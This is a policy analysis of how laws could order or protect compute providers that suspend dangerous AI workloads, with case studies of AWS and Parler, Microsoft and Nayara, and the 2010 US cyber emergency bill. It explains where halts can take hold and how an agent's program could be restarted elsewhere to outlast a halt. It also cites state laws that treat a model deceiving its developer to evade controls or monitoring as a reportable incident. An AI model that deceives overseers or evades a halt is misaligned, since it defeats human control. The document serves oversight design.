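# Ordering Compute Providers to Halt Dangerous AI, or Protecting Them When They Choose To

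## What a duty to suspend and a protection for suspending each change

A compute provider is a company that rents out or houses the computers that others use to train or run artificial intelligence. Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud are compute providers, as are companies that own data-center buildings and lease space in them. A model operator is a company that runs an AI model and offers it to users. Some model operators own their computers, but many rent them. A customer's workload is the set of computing jobs it has on a provider's machines, whether they train a new model or answer users' requests.

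Large AI models need many specialized processors and stop running when those processors stop. A compute provider can therefore halt a system when its operator cannot or will not. Such a halt is usually a suspension, which temporarily stops a workload or account but preserves the data so that work can resume if the alarm was false.

Lawmakers who want providers to use this power in an emergency can choose between two basic designs. Under a suspension duty, an authorized official orders the halt, and the provider pays a penalty if it refuses. Under a safe harbor, the provider decides whether to suspend, and the law shields it from liability if it does so in good faith. Either design can lead to over-suspension, where providers halt workloads that should have kept running, such as a hospital's scheduling system that shares an account with a suspect model. Either can also lead to under-suspension,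 where a workload that should have been stopped keeps running.

### Where a halt can take hold

The layer closest to the user is the model operator's interface, the website or API through which people and other software send requests. The operator can see each request's contents and the account that sent it, and can block one user, one kind of request or the whole model. A compute provider is not involved at this layer unless it is also the operator.

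The operator's own account with a cloud company sits beneath the interface. According to *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), which draws on privacy policies and conversations with providers, cloud companies hold account-level data such as names, billing addresses, card details, internet addresses, device identifiers and times of access. A customer who wants to hide can fake much of this. Closing the account stops everything the customer runs with that provider, including harmless jobs.

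An account contains virtual machines (shares of a physical computer, divided by software and rented out as if each were a whole computer) and clusters (groups of linked machines that work on one job). The provider can target individual machines or clusters instead of the whole account, and it has more information at this level. Its billing records show which hardware a customer rented and for how many hours, and Heim and colleagues consider these records very hard or impossible for the customer to alter. Providers also log power consumption and the traffic between machines, and some track how hard each processor is working.

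Such figures allow decent guesses about the type of work. A frontier training run in 2024 would probably have shown up as tens of thousands of processors running at a fairly constant rate and exchanging data in regular patterns, with little internet traffic. Heim and colleagues cite classifiers, trained on records from more than 3,000 workloads, that distinguished ten model architectures with 95% accuracy. They doubt that the classifiers would be as accurate in a commercial data center, because researchers had mostly generated the test workloads themselves on a few hardware set-ups. Even a 5% error rate would mean fifty mistakes across a thousand workloads, which may be too many when false alarms go to a regulator.

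More fundamentally, providers cannot determine intent or effect from any of these signals. Two models of the same size, one drafting contracts and the other breaking into a bank, can look similar from the outside. The difference is in the code and data, which providers typically cannot retain or inspect, by design. "Confidential computing", which would let customers prove facts about a workload without exposing it, might one day give providers some of this information, but customers would have to adopt it first.

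The lowest-level option is to cut the building's electricity. This works on any machine, whatever software it runs, but it stops every workload on the circuit. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, a legal study of how to halt AI systems, adds that a power cut may corrupt the logs investigators would use to reconstruct events. A power cut that destroys data is a shutdown and hardly counts as a suspension.

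"Data-center operator" can describe either a cloud company or a landlord of data-center space, but the two control different things. The cloud company owns the machines and runs the software that assigns them to customers, so it can freeze one account or one cluster without affecting other customers. The landlord supplies floor space, cooling, power and a network connection to a tenant who brings its own machines. It knows who signed the lease and how much electricity the tenant uses. It can lock the tenant out or cut the power, and if the tenant is itself a cloud company, cutting the power also affects customers the landlord doesn't know. Perez's chart of control points reflects this difference by assigning the server on which an agent's program runs to the deployer or a cloud operator, and the power supply to the utility or the data center. Heim and colleagues rate account closure as highly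 feasible, but they assume a provider with both physical and software control over its own hardware, and a landlord has only physical control.

One provider's halt may also fail to stop the activity. Perez is concerned mainly with agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by operating other software. An agent consists of a model and a program that calls the model and passes its instructions to tools. The two commonly run on different companies' servers. If the program's host shuts down its server, someone may restart the program elsewhere. If the model's host stops the model from answering, the program keeps running, and instructions already issued may still take effect. Neither step reverses messages already sent or payments already placed. An official who wants a complete halt may need to reach several providers, and a provider acting alone may not know who the others are.

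### Combining the designs

A suspension duty and a safe harbor address different concerns, so a legislature can adopt either, both or neither. It can also add compliance immunity to a duty, which protects the provider from liability for obeying an official order. The table shows what happens to the provider under four arrangements.

| Arrangement | The provider halts on its own judgment | An official asks for a halt and the provider refuses | The provider does as the official asks and the customer sues |
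|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | The contract decides | No penalty | The contract decides |
| Safe harbor only | Protected if in good faith | No penalty | Protected if in good faith |
| Duty only | The contract decides | Penalty | The provider must argue that the law left it no choice |
| Duty with compliance immunity | The contract decides | Penalty | Protected |

Compliance immunity differs from a safe harbor because it begins only when the order arrives. A provider that spots trouble at 2 a.m. and acts at once has no more protection than it would without the law, but it would be immune if it waited for an order at 9 a.m. A legislature that wants to remove this incentive to wait can add a safe harbor to the last row of the table, since the two designs are compatible.

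A duty to suspend without immunity is the harshest arrangement for the provider, because the state can penalize it for refusing and its customer can sue it for obeying. Courts may well accept legal compulsion as a defense, but the provider has to decide whether to comply before any court has ruled on that defense.

Heim and colleagues observed in 2024 that the most advanced AI work was taking place at, or in partnership with, the largest cloud companies. When one company both runs the model and owns the machines, a safe harbor adds little because there is no separate developer to sue over a suspension, though the company may still fear claims from users who depend on the model. An order to suspend would bind it like any other provider.

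Both designs differ from a capability requirement, which obliges a company to be technically able to suspend, whether or not anyone ever orders it to. Two laws that Perez examines show that the ability to suspend and the power to order a suspension can exist separately. The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have a stop button or a similar procedure that halts them in a safe state, but it gives no public authority the power to use it. A business using such a system must suspend its use when it has reason to see a risk, but the business judges the risk itself. South Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization comes close to the reverse. The head of any central government agency may require a provider to activate an emergency shutdown when people's lives or bodies are in imminent danger, and the provider must comply unless it has good cause not to. However, the responsible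 minister may only recommend that providers build the shutdown function. Neither law covers the servers, processors or power supply on which an AI system depends.

Compute providers routinely close accounts, but they are much less able to suspend only part of a customer's work. A requirement to be able to suspend one model, and leave the customer's other work untouched, would demand something that providers could not do in 2024 without looking into the customer's code or data.

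### The provider as enforcer

Heim and colleagues place suspension within a broader account of what compute providers could do for regulators, and they distinguish four roles:

- As a securer, the provider protects models and data from theft, with guards and locks at the building and firewalls on the network.
- As a record keeper, it retains information on who used how much computing power, which helps investigators after an incident.
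- As a verifier, it checks customers' identities and compares what they have declared with what the machines are doing.
- As an enforcer, it limits a customer's access to computing power or cuts it off.

The suspension duty and the safe harbor both concern the compute provider's role as an enforcer. In the paper's examples, a provider could act for a regulator, by carrying out a government's decision to deny a developer a license, or on its own initiative, by writing safety conditions into its terms of service and enforcing them. The measures can be modest. A provider might withhold computing power for a large training run until the developer proves that it has notified the government, or slow a workload during an inquiry, much as a bank holds a suspicious transfer.

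Heim and colleagues insist on keeping enforcement separate from verification, because a provider can act on intelligence that it could not have gathered itself. Under a suspension duty, the official supplies that intelligence and the provider carries out the halt. A provider relying on a safe harbor has to recognize the danger itself or depend on a tip from someone else. Given what providers can see, one that acts alone will more often know that a customer is large than that it is dangerous. This favors the duty, but only if the official has relevant information. Developers usually learn first, and most fully, what their models can do and what has gone wrong with them, so much depends on how quickly that knowledge reaches someone who can order or carry out a halt.

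### What the law required at the end of 2026

Perez surveyed forty instruments for governing AI, including statutes, technical standards and companies' own safety frameworks. He found that seven contain some kind of binding requirement to stop, but none of these requirements covers the infrastructure a running system depends on. The survey left out laws on older activities that now involve AI, so it does not establish what general emergency powers over networks or electricity might already allow. An American bill and a British proposal, both from 2026, would create dedicated shutdown powers.

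In the United States, the two best-known state laws on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, require developers to report critical safety incidents, which each law defines. California's law, SB 53, took effect at the start of 2026, and New York's, the RAISE Act, takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), California's definition includes a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury. It also includes cases where a catastrophic risk materializes. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described such a risk as one that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Both laws also count cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception materially raises catastrophic risk and occurs outside a test designed to provoke it.

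California gives a developer 15 days to report to the state's Office of Emergency Services. New York gives 72 hours, and reports go to a new office in its Department of Financial Services. The legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) singles out the shorter deadline as a marked departure from California's model. If death or serious injury is imminent, both states require the developer to tell an authority, such as a law enforcement agency, within 24 hours.

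Perez finds that neither statute specifies what the recipient of a report should do next or ensures that it has the expertise, staff or legal authority to intervene. A developer faces a civil penalty if it fails to report, but it meets its reporting duty by reporting on time, even if it leaves the model running.

The reports are also a poor way of alerting a compute provider. According to the insurance publisher IRMI, a report in New York must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain statement of what happened, and whether the developer was using the model internally. That list does not include the compute provider's name. CalMatters (2025) reported that nobody can obtain California's reports through public records requests, and that even the copies sent to legislators and the governor may have trade secrets blacked out. The Office of Emergency Services' first annual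 report on these incidents is due to the legislature on January 1, 2027. Both states also let members of the public file reports, which presumably includes cloud companies, but the reporting channel does not protect a company that also suspends service.

Later changes have not closed the gap. The amendments that New York's governor signed on March 27, 2026 brought the RAISE Act closer to California's law and gave the Department of Financial Services broad powers to write and enforce rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Perez, who took the amended text into account when writing in October, still found no authority in it to interrupt a model. Congress has mostly debated whether to override state laws. A draft bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June would have barred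 states from regulating AI development for three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). By December 1, Trahan was reworking another bill, the FRONTIER Act, so that it would override only weaker state laws and would expand incident reporting, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). The roundup also reports that Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, called for government authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models.

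Perez proposes both a capability requirement and a suspension duty. Whoever controls a point at which an agent can be halted would have to maintain the means to halt it, and an agency could order compute providers, among others, to interrupt a specified activity when serious harm is imminent. The agency would have to give reasons for each order, limit the disruption to other users, and set the conditions for resuming. The order would expire after a short period unless the agency showed again that it was necessary, and affected parties could seek prompt review. These limits guard against over-suspension, and each adds something the official must write or establish before issuing the order.

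### Four questions for every case

Governments and companies have halted computing services before, in disputes and emergencies often unrelated to AI. The same four questions apply to each of those cases and to each proposal for a new power.

- What does the arrangement lead the provider to do? The answer depends on the cost of halting wrongly compared with the cost of failing to halt, and on which of the two the provider would bear.
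- What does enforcement take? A duty needs an official with authority, a way to reach the right company and a penalty large enough to matter. A safe harbor needs none of these, but a court may later have to decide whether the provider acted in good faith.
- Who resists, and why? Customers fear losing service, providers fear liability and the loss of customers' trust, and civil-liberties groups may fear a government that can switch off a service it dislikes.
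- How long does a halt take? The clock starts when someone first has reason for alarm and runs until the last relevant machine stops. Switching off an account is probably the shortest part of that interval; finding out whose account it is, and deciding to act, can take far longer.

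## Suspension under contract: Amazon and Parler, Microsoft and Nayara

A safe harbor is useful only to the extent that it removes legal risk. The large cloud companies write their own customer contracts, and the standard terms already give them much of the protection that a safe harbor would offer.

### What the standard terms allow

The AWS (2026) customer agreement, last updated on June 1, lets the company suspend any or all of a customer's services "immediately upon notice" if it reasonably determines that one of several grounds exists. These include use that may pose a security risk to AWS or any third party, use that may expose AWS or someone else to liability, suspected fraud, unpaid bills and a material breach of the agreement. An AI system that was breaking into other companies' networks would fall under the security ground. A model that its developer merely found hard to control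 is a less certain case, though AWS could point to the liability it might face if the model did harm. AWS can give notice by email, which takes effect when AWS sends it.

A suspended customer has few remedies. Cloud companies normally compensate for downtime with service credits, which reduce later bills, but AWS gives none for a period of suspension and may keep charging fees. The agreement also excludes claims for lost profits, lost customers and the unavailability of the service itself. Any other claim cannot exceed what the customer paid for the affected services in the previous twelve months. American customers must arbitrate all but small claims and cannot bring class actions.

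AWS may also terminate a contract immediately to comply with the law or with "requests of governmental entities". An official who has no power to order a halt might therefore get one by asking. AWS normally leaves a departing customer's data in place for 30 days, but it doesn't promise to do so when it terminates at a government's request. A provider that wants to stop a model and keep the evidence would do better to use its right to suspend. If the government issues an order, AWS has something close to compliance immunity by contract, because another clause excuses failures that result from "acts or orders of government" beyond its reasonable control.

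Google's terms have a similar liability cap. *Google Cloud Terms* (2026), from ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms of service, lists it as twelve months' fees or $500, whichever is greater. An older Google clause, which appears in Law Insider's *Common use of Emergency Security Issues Clause in Contracts*, allowed automatic suspension when a customer's prohibited use could disrupt Google's services or network, or could let outsiders into them. Google promised to keep the suspension as narrow and short as the problem allowed. A model attacking a bank from Google's machines might not have met that definition of an emergency, because the damage would have been outside Google's systems. *Google Cloud Terms* also describes a September update that widened the grounds for suspending customers whom Google considers a financial or behavioral risk.

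Oracle promises the customer more. In a clause that Law Insider found in 62 contracts, Oracle agrees to give advance notice when practicable and lawful, to make the customer's data available as it stood on the day of suspension, and to try to restore service promptly once the problem is over. The customer must still pay during the suspension.

### Amazon and Parler

AWS used its right to suspend Parler, a social network popular with American conservatives, in January 2021. Parler had rented its computing from AWS since 2018 and preferred to remove as few posts as possible. *Order Denying Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2021), from the US District Court for the Western District of Washington, gives the chronology. AWS said it had complained to Parler repeatedly over several weeks about posts encouraging violence. On January 6, supporters of President Trump attacked the US Capitol. Parler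 later acknowledged a backlog of about 26,000 posts that potentially encouraged violence and blamed the backlog on a surge of new users.

On January 9, AWS emailed Parler that it would suspend the account at 11:59 p.m. the next day. AWS said it was doing so because Parler could not comply with its terms and posed a risk to public safety. Parler went offline overnight and, on the morning of January 11, asked the federal court in Seattle to order AWS to restore service.

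For its contract claim, Parler relied on a clause that gave a party in material breach 30 days to fix the breach before the other party could terminate. But the next clause let AWS terminate immediately whenever it had the right to suspend, and AWS had that right as soon as it determined that Parler was in breach. AWS insisted that it had only suspended the account. Judge Barbara Rothstein thought the difference did not matter at that stage, because the contract allowed suspension and termination in the same circumstances. She found that Parler had not shown it was likely to win, because it did not deny that posts on its site violated AWS's acceptable use policy.

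Parler also alleged that AWS had conspired with Twitter to weaken a competitor, in violation of antitrust law. Parler offered no evidence that the two companies had acted together, and AWS could not have suspended Twitter for similar posts because it did not yet host Twitter's main service. Parler's third claim was that AWS had wrongfully interfered with its business relationships. The judge cited a rule in Washington State law that exercising one's legal interests in good faith is not improper interference. That rule already gives a provider with a contractual right to suspend some of the protection a safe harbor would.

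The judge then considered the harm to each side. Parler said it faced extinction, which can justify an injunction, but it had also admitted that money could compensate for much of its loss. She accepted that Parler might suffer more financially, but weighed this against AWS's interest in keeping its machines from being used to promote violence. She also rejected the idea that the public interest favored forcing AWS to host posts that promoted violence.

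She ruled on January 21, ten days after Parler sued, without deciding the underlying claims. Parler had been offline while the court deliberated, except for a bare-bones site that relied on a Russian-owned service, according to Rosenblatt (2021), in *Parler loses early legal battle to get its Trump-friendly social network back*. In an emergency that lasts hours or days, a provider that halts service will usually have achieved its purpose before any judge can review the decision.

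An AI developer would probably be better able to dispute the facts than Parler was. Anyone could read Parler's posts, and Parler conceded that some of them broke the rules. A cloud company that halts a suspect model may have only billing records, traffic patterns and a tip to show an arbitrator, while the customer denies everything. AWS's terms have also become slightly more favorable to customers. In 2021 AWS only had to determine that Parler was in breach. Now its determination must be reasonable and the breach must be material. AWS can also terminate immediately on one of the grounds for suspension only if the customer cannot remedy the problem or has not done so within 30 days of suspension. AWS still has the right to suspend at once, which matters most in an emergency.

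### Microsoft and Nayara

A government decision triggered Microsoft's dispute with Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner part-owned by Rosneft, Russia's state oil company. Nayara has about 8% of India's refining capacity and 7% of its fuel stations, according to S&P Global. The European Union sanctioned Nayara's refinery on July 18, 2025, and Microsoft then cut the company off from services including email and cloud access. Nayara complained that it had lost access to its own data despite holding fully paid licenses, according to The Week's *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court* (2025).

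The Council of the European Union's *Council Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1476* (2025), adopted the same day, added 14 people and 41 entities to a sanctions list. An older law, *Council Regulation (EU) No 269/2014* (2014), freezes a listed company's assets and prohibits others from making "funds or economic resources" available to it, directly or indirectly. Economic resources are assets of any kind, tangible or intangible, other than money, that can be used to obtain money, goods or services. A software license fits this definition fairly well. An email service or an hour of computing is harder to place, because the definition covers assets and does not mention services as a kind of asset.

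It was also unclear whether the prohibition applied to Nayara's supplier. Thyagarajan's *Nayara Energy withdraws plea against Microsoft after services restored* reports that Nayara's contract was with Microsoft's Indian subsidiary, and that Nayara argued neither the contract nor Indian law gave any basis for the suspension. Nayara accused Microsoft of acting on a "unilateral interpretation" of the sanctions.

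The length of the outage is uncertain. ThePrint dates the cut-off to Monday, July 28. Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025) says service was restored "days after" Microsoft ended it, which suggests an earlier start. Nayara says Microsoft gave no prior warning, according to Mishra's *Delhi HC to hear Nayara's plea for service restoration from Microsoft*.

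On July 28, a Delhi High Court judge heard Nayara's request for an interim order to keep the services running, in *Nayara Energy Limited versus Microsoft Corporation (India) Pvt. Ltd* (2025). Nobody appeared for Microsoft. The judge did not order Microsoft to restore the services, but he gave it notice to appear two days later. Microsoft restored them before that hearing. Nayara still wanted the court to proceed with the main matter, but the court closed the case on July 30, left all rights and arguments open, and allowed Nayara to file again if necessary. On August 6 the court added that Nayara could put its grievances to Microsoft, which would have to address them.

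The court's orders contain no ruling for either side, although Nayara announced that the court had disposed of the petition in its favor. The headline of WorldECR's *Indian court rules for sanctioned refiner in Microsoft services dispute* (2025) reflects Nayara's claim. Nayara's lawyers told the judge on July 28 that the suspension had caused immense prejudice, but after the services were restored, the company said its business had continued without disruption. Hydrocarbon Processing reported that the refinery had to cut output, but attributed this to a shortage of fuel storage and to shipowners who wanted to end their contracts after the sanctions.

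Microsoft probably read an uncertain legal duty broadly when it suspended service, then more narrowly when it restored it. The EU had not lifted the sanctions when service resumed, and Microsoft said it was still discussing continuity of service with the EU. If the regulation had clearly required the suspension, Microsoft would have broken the law by ending it, and a company with a large European business would be unlikely to do that and then announce it.

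An official exemption is another possibility. National authorities can authorize supplies to a listed company on certain grounds, such as extraordinary expenses. For that ground, the authority must notify other member states and the European Commission at least two weeks beforehand, but Microsoft restored service only twelve days after the sanctions. Officials may also have reassured Microsoft informally. The issue could return in Britain, which put Nayara on its own sanctions list on October 15, according to Lursoft's *Nayara Energy Limited* (2025).

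EU sanctions law also contains a safe harbor. Under Better Regulation's *Article 10* (2014), a company that withholds resources in good faith, on the basis that the sanctions call for it, is not liable unless someone proves that it was negligent. A company unsure of its duty therefore risks little under EU law by stopping supply, while continuing could put it in breach. This encourages companies to suspend service even when the sanctions may not require it. A suspension duty for AI would have the same effect if officials described a dangerous customer or model in general terms and left providers to work out which workloads they meant. Providers would have less to work out if the order identified the account and the machines.

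### What a provider could still owe

Standard terms may not govern the customers that matter most in an AI emergency. The developers of the most capable models buy enough computing to negotiate their own contracts, which can include longer notice periods, higher liability caps or narrower grounds for suspension. These contracts are usually confidential. Law Insider's *Termination by AWS Clause Samples* includes a clause for a customer that has committed to spend a certain amount with AWS. If AWS terminates for cause, the customer must pay AWS a "Return Amount". A large developer with such a clause would have a financial reason to dispute whether AWS had cause.

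Even an unmodified cap rises with the amount the customer pays. A business that pays AWS $100,000 a year can recover at most $100,000, while a developer that pays $2 billion a year can recover up to $2 billion. The exclusions for lost profits and unavailability would keep most claims far below the cap, but a provider's lawyers would still have to consider it.

Third parties never agreed to the exclusions or the cap. Suppose a hospital relies on an AI company's model, AWS halts the model, and a patient is harmed. AWS's agreement requires the AI company to defend AWS against third-party claims about the company's use of the services and about disputes with the company's own users. The company could reply that the patient's claim concerns AWS's decision to suspend, not the company's use of the services. The promise to defend AWS is also worth little if the emergency has bankrupted the company.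 The patient would have difficulty winning, because courts do not readily hold a supplier liable for stopping a service to people with whom it has no contract. But if the patient did win, the contract would not cap the damages.

Providers could also be liable under foreign law. For customers in the European Union, AWS's agreement lifts the liability exclusions and cap in cases of gross negligence or willful misconduct. A suspension is always deliberate, so a customer that considered it unjustified could try to call it willful misconduct. Good faith should be a strong defense, but a court applying Luxembourg law would decide whether to accept it. AWS's Indian customers have contracts under Indian law and arbitrate in New Delhi. An American safe harbor would not bind the tribunals in either place, just as the EU's safe harbor did not keep Nayara from suing in India.

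### How much risk a safe harbor would remove

One argument that a safe harbor would add little is that contracts already protect providers. They can suspend service at once, owe almost nothing if the suspension is justified, and have a cap on what they owe if it is mistaken. In the one dispute where a court gave reasons, it sided with the provider. Providers are probably deterred more by the prospect of losing customers. Suppose a customer pays $100 million a year and would have stayed for another five years. Under standard terms, a wrongful suspension could cost the provider at most $100 million in damages, and probably much less. If the customer leaves over it, the provider loses $500 million in revenue, or $150 million in profit at a 30% margin, and no statute can make the customer stay. Microsoft restored Nayara's service before any court had ordered it to, which fits this account, although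 the threat of an order may have helped.

Defenders of a safe harbor can answer that in an emergency, a provider has to rely on its contract with that particular customer, not a typical one. Its lawyer must decide, with incomplete evidence, whether the danger is a "security risk" and whether the company's judgment is reasonable. A statute that protected good-faith suspensions regardless of the contract would make that decision faster. It could also cover claims by injured third parties, who are not bound by the contract between the provider and its customer. The Parler ruling is of limited help to a provider whose customer denies any breach.

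Each argument is right about a different kind of customer. For an American customer on standard terms, a safe harbor would remove almost no risk, because those terms leave the provider with little. For a large AI developer, it would remove any liability that the negotiated contract had restored, which could be substantial, but only if the statute overrode the contract. Its most certain benefit would be against third-party claims in American courts, which are improbable but potentially very large. It would not protect the provider from claims abroad or lost business.

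A negligence exception in the statute, like the EU's, could shrink these gains further by letting a customer argue that the provider should have checked its evidence more carefully, much as a customer can now argue that AWS's determination was unreasonable. To protect providers more than existing contracts do, a safe harbor would need to override negotiated terms, cover third-party claims, and protect a provider that acted honestly on evidence that later proved wrong.

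## From emergency orders to voluntary action in US cybersecurity law, 2010 to 2026

A cloud company's contracts let it halt a customer but never require it to. Congress faced a similar gap in cybersecurity, because private companies own many of the networks and power plants that an attacker might disrupt. In 2010 a Senate committee proposed letting the president order those companies to act in an emergency, with immunity for obeying. The full Senate never voted on the bill. The law that Congress passed in 2015 instead protects companies that voluntarily monitor their networks and share what they learn about attacks.

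### The emergency power in the 2010 bill

Senators Joe Lieberman, Susan Collins and Tom Carper introduced the bill, S. 3480, in June 2010. The president already had, and still has, the power under section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 to close or take over facilities for wire communication once he proclaims a state or threat of war. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2010), which Lieberman chaired, understood this as a power to shut down a whole network. It was unsure whether the president could order anything smaller, such as blocking one known piece of malicious code. It also doubted that he could direct companies outside the communications industry, such as electricity generators. Jamie Gorelick, a former deputy attorney general, had raised the same doubt in February 2010 while playing the attorney general in a simulated cyberattack on the United States.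 She warned several times that no settled law defined what the president could tell private companies to do.

The U.S. Senate's *Protecting Cyberspace as a National Asset Act of 2010* (2010) would have created a new power that worked in four steps. In the version that the committee approved, they were:

1. The Department of Homeland Security lists "covered critical infrastructure", meaning particular systems whose disruption would cause a national or regional catastrophe. Their owners prepare response plans for a cyber emergency.
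2. The president declares a national cyber emergency when someone is exploiting a weakness, or is about to, in a way that threatens listed systems. The declaration has to specify which systems it covers.
3. The director of a new cybersecurity center within the department tells the owners to carry out their plans, and can order further emergency measures. These must be the least disruptive means feasible.
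4. The owners comply immediately. An owner can propose a different measure that would work at least as well, but it has to follow the order until the director approves the substitute.

The threshold for the list was high. According to the committee, the department judged a catastrophe by a combination of factors, such as more than 2,500 prompt deaths, more than $25 billion in economic damage in the first year, or mass evacuations lasting over a month.

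An emergency measure would expire after 30 days unless the director explained in writing why it was still necessary and the president reaffirmed the emergency. The committee said any extension beyond 120 days would need the approval of Congress, but the bill allows a first extension and then up to three more, which could be read as permitting 150 days. The president would have to notify Congress before the director issued orders, or afterwards if there was no time. That exception would have mattered in an attack lasting hours, because it left the president's declaration as the only step required before an order.

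Owners would have been immune from lawsuits over the direct consequences of carrying out an emergency measure in good faith, as long as the director certified to the court that they had followed the order. Without a certificate, an owner could still have won by showing that it had probably followed the order. The immunity would also have covered landlords and technology suppliers acting on the owner's behalf.

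People who suffered serious physical injury or substantial damage to their homes, and the families of those who died, could still sue. They could not recover punitive damages, and the federal government would defend the company and pay any award. This would have dealt with the third-party claims that cloud contracts leave open. For example, an injured hospital patient could have recovered damages at taxpayers' expense.

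The bill described the penalty for refusing in much less detail. It says that anyone who violates the emergency provisions "shall be liable for a civil penalty", but gives no amount or method for calculating one. Only the director could enforce it. A company that expected an order to cost it hundreds of millions of dollars could not have calculated the penalty for refusing.

Like any compliance immunity, this one applied only after an order was issued. The committee said it didn't intend to stop owners from taking additional steps on their own, but the bill gave them no comparable protection for doing so.

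The power also would not have reached most companies whose systems might be used to launch an attack. It bound only the owners of listed systems, which were the likely targets. If an AI model were attacking an electric utility, the director could have ordered the utility to block the traffic, but he could have ordered the model's cloud provider to suspend the model only if the provider's own systems were also listed. A duty to suspend dangerous AI has to bind the company hosting it, which may not be critical infrastructure under any definition.

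### The "internet kill switch"

Critics called S. 3480 an internet kill switch, a term that the sponsors of the AI Kill Switch Act chose for their own bill in 2026. An earlier proposal by Senators Jay Rockefeller and Olympia Snowe would have let the government "order the disconnection" of certain networks or websites, according to CNET's *Senators propose granting president emergency Internet power* (2010). S. 3480 didn't use those words, but it required companies to obey emergency measures that it didn't list, which could have included disconnection. Critics could also point to a CNN interview in which Lieberman said that China's government could disconnect parts of its internet in a war and that "we need to have that here too". IVN's opinion piece *Internet kill switch would pose a clear and present danger* (2010) quoted the remark as evidence of the bill's inspiration.

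Free-market groups objected to government control of private property. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Lieberman-Collins-Carper Bill Threatens Nation's Cybersecurity* (2010) said the bill would let the president take control of critical private networks, and urged lawmakers not to centralize cyber risk management. Other critics wrote to the sponsors asking for stronger free speech and privacy protections, according to Berkeley Technology Law Journal's *Internet kill switch legislation* (2011).

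The day before the committee's vote, the bill's sponsors, Lieberman and Collins (2010), replied in *Myth vs. Reality* that the president already had a kill switch in the 1934 law. He could use it without advance notice to Congress and keep using it for six months after the threat of war had passed. They said their bill would make him less likely to use that power by giving him a more precise one. They pointed to the bill's time limits, the least-disruptive rule and the high threshold for listing a system, and noted that the department could not list a system solely because of speech that the First Amendment protects.

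The reply was right that the new power allowed a narrower range of actions, but the bill left the 1934 law in place, so a president would have had both. The new power was also available in more situations. It required only an imminent attack on a listed system, which could come from a criminal gang, whereas the 1934 law required a state or threat of war.

The first draft had given critics more reason to worry, because it set no conditions for declaring an emergency and let the president renew one every 30 days without limit. *Lieberman-Collins cybersecurity bill clears committee* (Corbin, 2010) reports that the committee added such conditions, a limit on renewals and a ban on taking control of listed systems before approving the bill unanimously. The committee didn't formally send the bill to the full Senate until December 15, less than three weeks before that Congress ended.

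In January 2011, President Hosni Mubarak cut off Egypt's internet during mass protests against his rule. The sponsors reintroduced their bill on February 17 as the Cybersecurity and Internet Freedom Act. They condemned Mubarak's action and presented the new bill as the one their committee had approved, with two additions (Congressional Record, 2011). Under the first, neither the president nor any other federal official or employee "shall have the authority to shut down the Internet" (U.S. Senate, 2011). The second allowed owners to challenge in court the government's decision to list their systems. Steve DelBianco of NetChoice, a coalition of online businesses, had complained that the earlier draft kept courts out entirely, according to eWeek's *U.S. Senators Say Cyber-Security Bill Different From Egypt's Web 'Kill Switch'*.

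The ban on shutting down "the Internet" addressed the slogan more than it limited the power, since an official could have complied with it and still ordered one listed network offline. Judicial review was a more substantial concession, but it covered the decision to list a system, which would happen long before any emergency. Owners would still have had to obey an emergency order at once.

The changes split the bill's critics. Bloomberg's *Senators Dump Internet 'Kill Switch' for Cyber-Attack Response* (2011) quoted the president of the Internet Security Alliance, an industry association, who welcomed them and called the kill switch a distraction. Civil-liberties groups still opposed broad government authority over the internet, according to the Berkeley Technology Law Journal. CIO's *US bill would prohibit Internet 'kill switch'* reported Lieberman's complaint that the kill-switch debate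 had overshadowed the rest of the bill. By May the Obama administration had drafted its own cybersecurity legislation without a shutdown power. In testimony to Congress, the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a civil-liberties group, called the omission wise.

### Voluntary standards also fail

Lieberman and Collins dropped the emergency power from their next major bill, the Cybersecurity Act of 2012. The original version would still have required owners of the most important infrastructure to meet security standards. When business groups and many Republicans objected, the sponsors made the standards voluntary in a July rewrite. Companies that adopted them would receive benefits, including protection from punitive damages after an attack.

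The US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, opposed the rewrite too. It argued that regulators could turn voluntary standards into mandatory ones, and that companies would divert money from security to compliance. Supporters needed 60 votes to end debate in the Senate, but the votes were 52 to 46 on August 2 and 51 to 47 on November 14.

The emergency power cannot have been the only obstacle, since the 2012 bill omitted it and still failed. Businesses also feared that an option would become an obligation, and a safe harbor for suspending AI workloads could raise the same fear. Once a statute protects providers that suspend in good faith, someone injured by a model that kept running could argue that the provider is liable because a careful one would have used the protection. A legislature can prevent this by stating that the safe harbor creates no duty to act.

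### What the 2015 Act protects

Congress did this in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. The Act concerns cyber threat indicators and defensive measures. A cyber threat indicator is a description of an attack or a weakness, such as the internet address an attack comes from. A defensive measure is something that detects or blocks an attack, such as a filter that rejects traffic from that address. Companies can share the filter by passing on its settings, and they can operate it by running it themselves.

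The law firm WilmerHale's *Critical National Security Law, CISA 2015, Set To Expire* (2025) explains that the Act lets companies monitor their own systems for cybersecurity purposes, and other organizations' systems with written consent, "notwithstanding any other provision of law". This clause overrides privacy and surveillance statutes that might otherwise make a company hesitate to inspect traffic. The Act also protects companies from liability for this monitoring.

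Companies may also share indicators and defensive measures with each other and with the government. The Act bars lawsuits over sharing that follows its rules. A company must first remove personal information that it knows is not directly related to the threat, and it generally has to use the Department of Homeland Security's system to share with the government. According to *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026), from the law firm Wiley Rein, competitors can also exchange threat information without violating antitrust law, and companies that give documents to the government keep their attorney-client privilege and the confidentiality of their business information.

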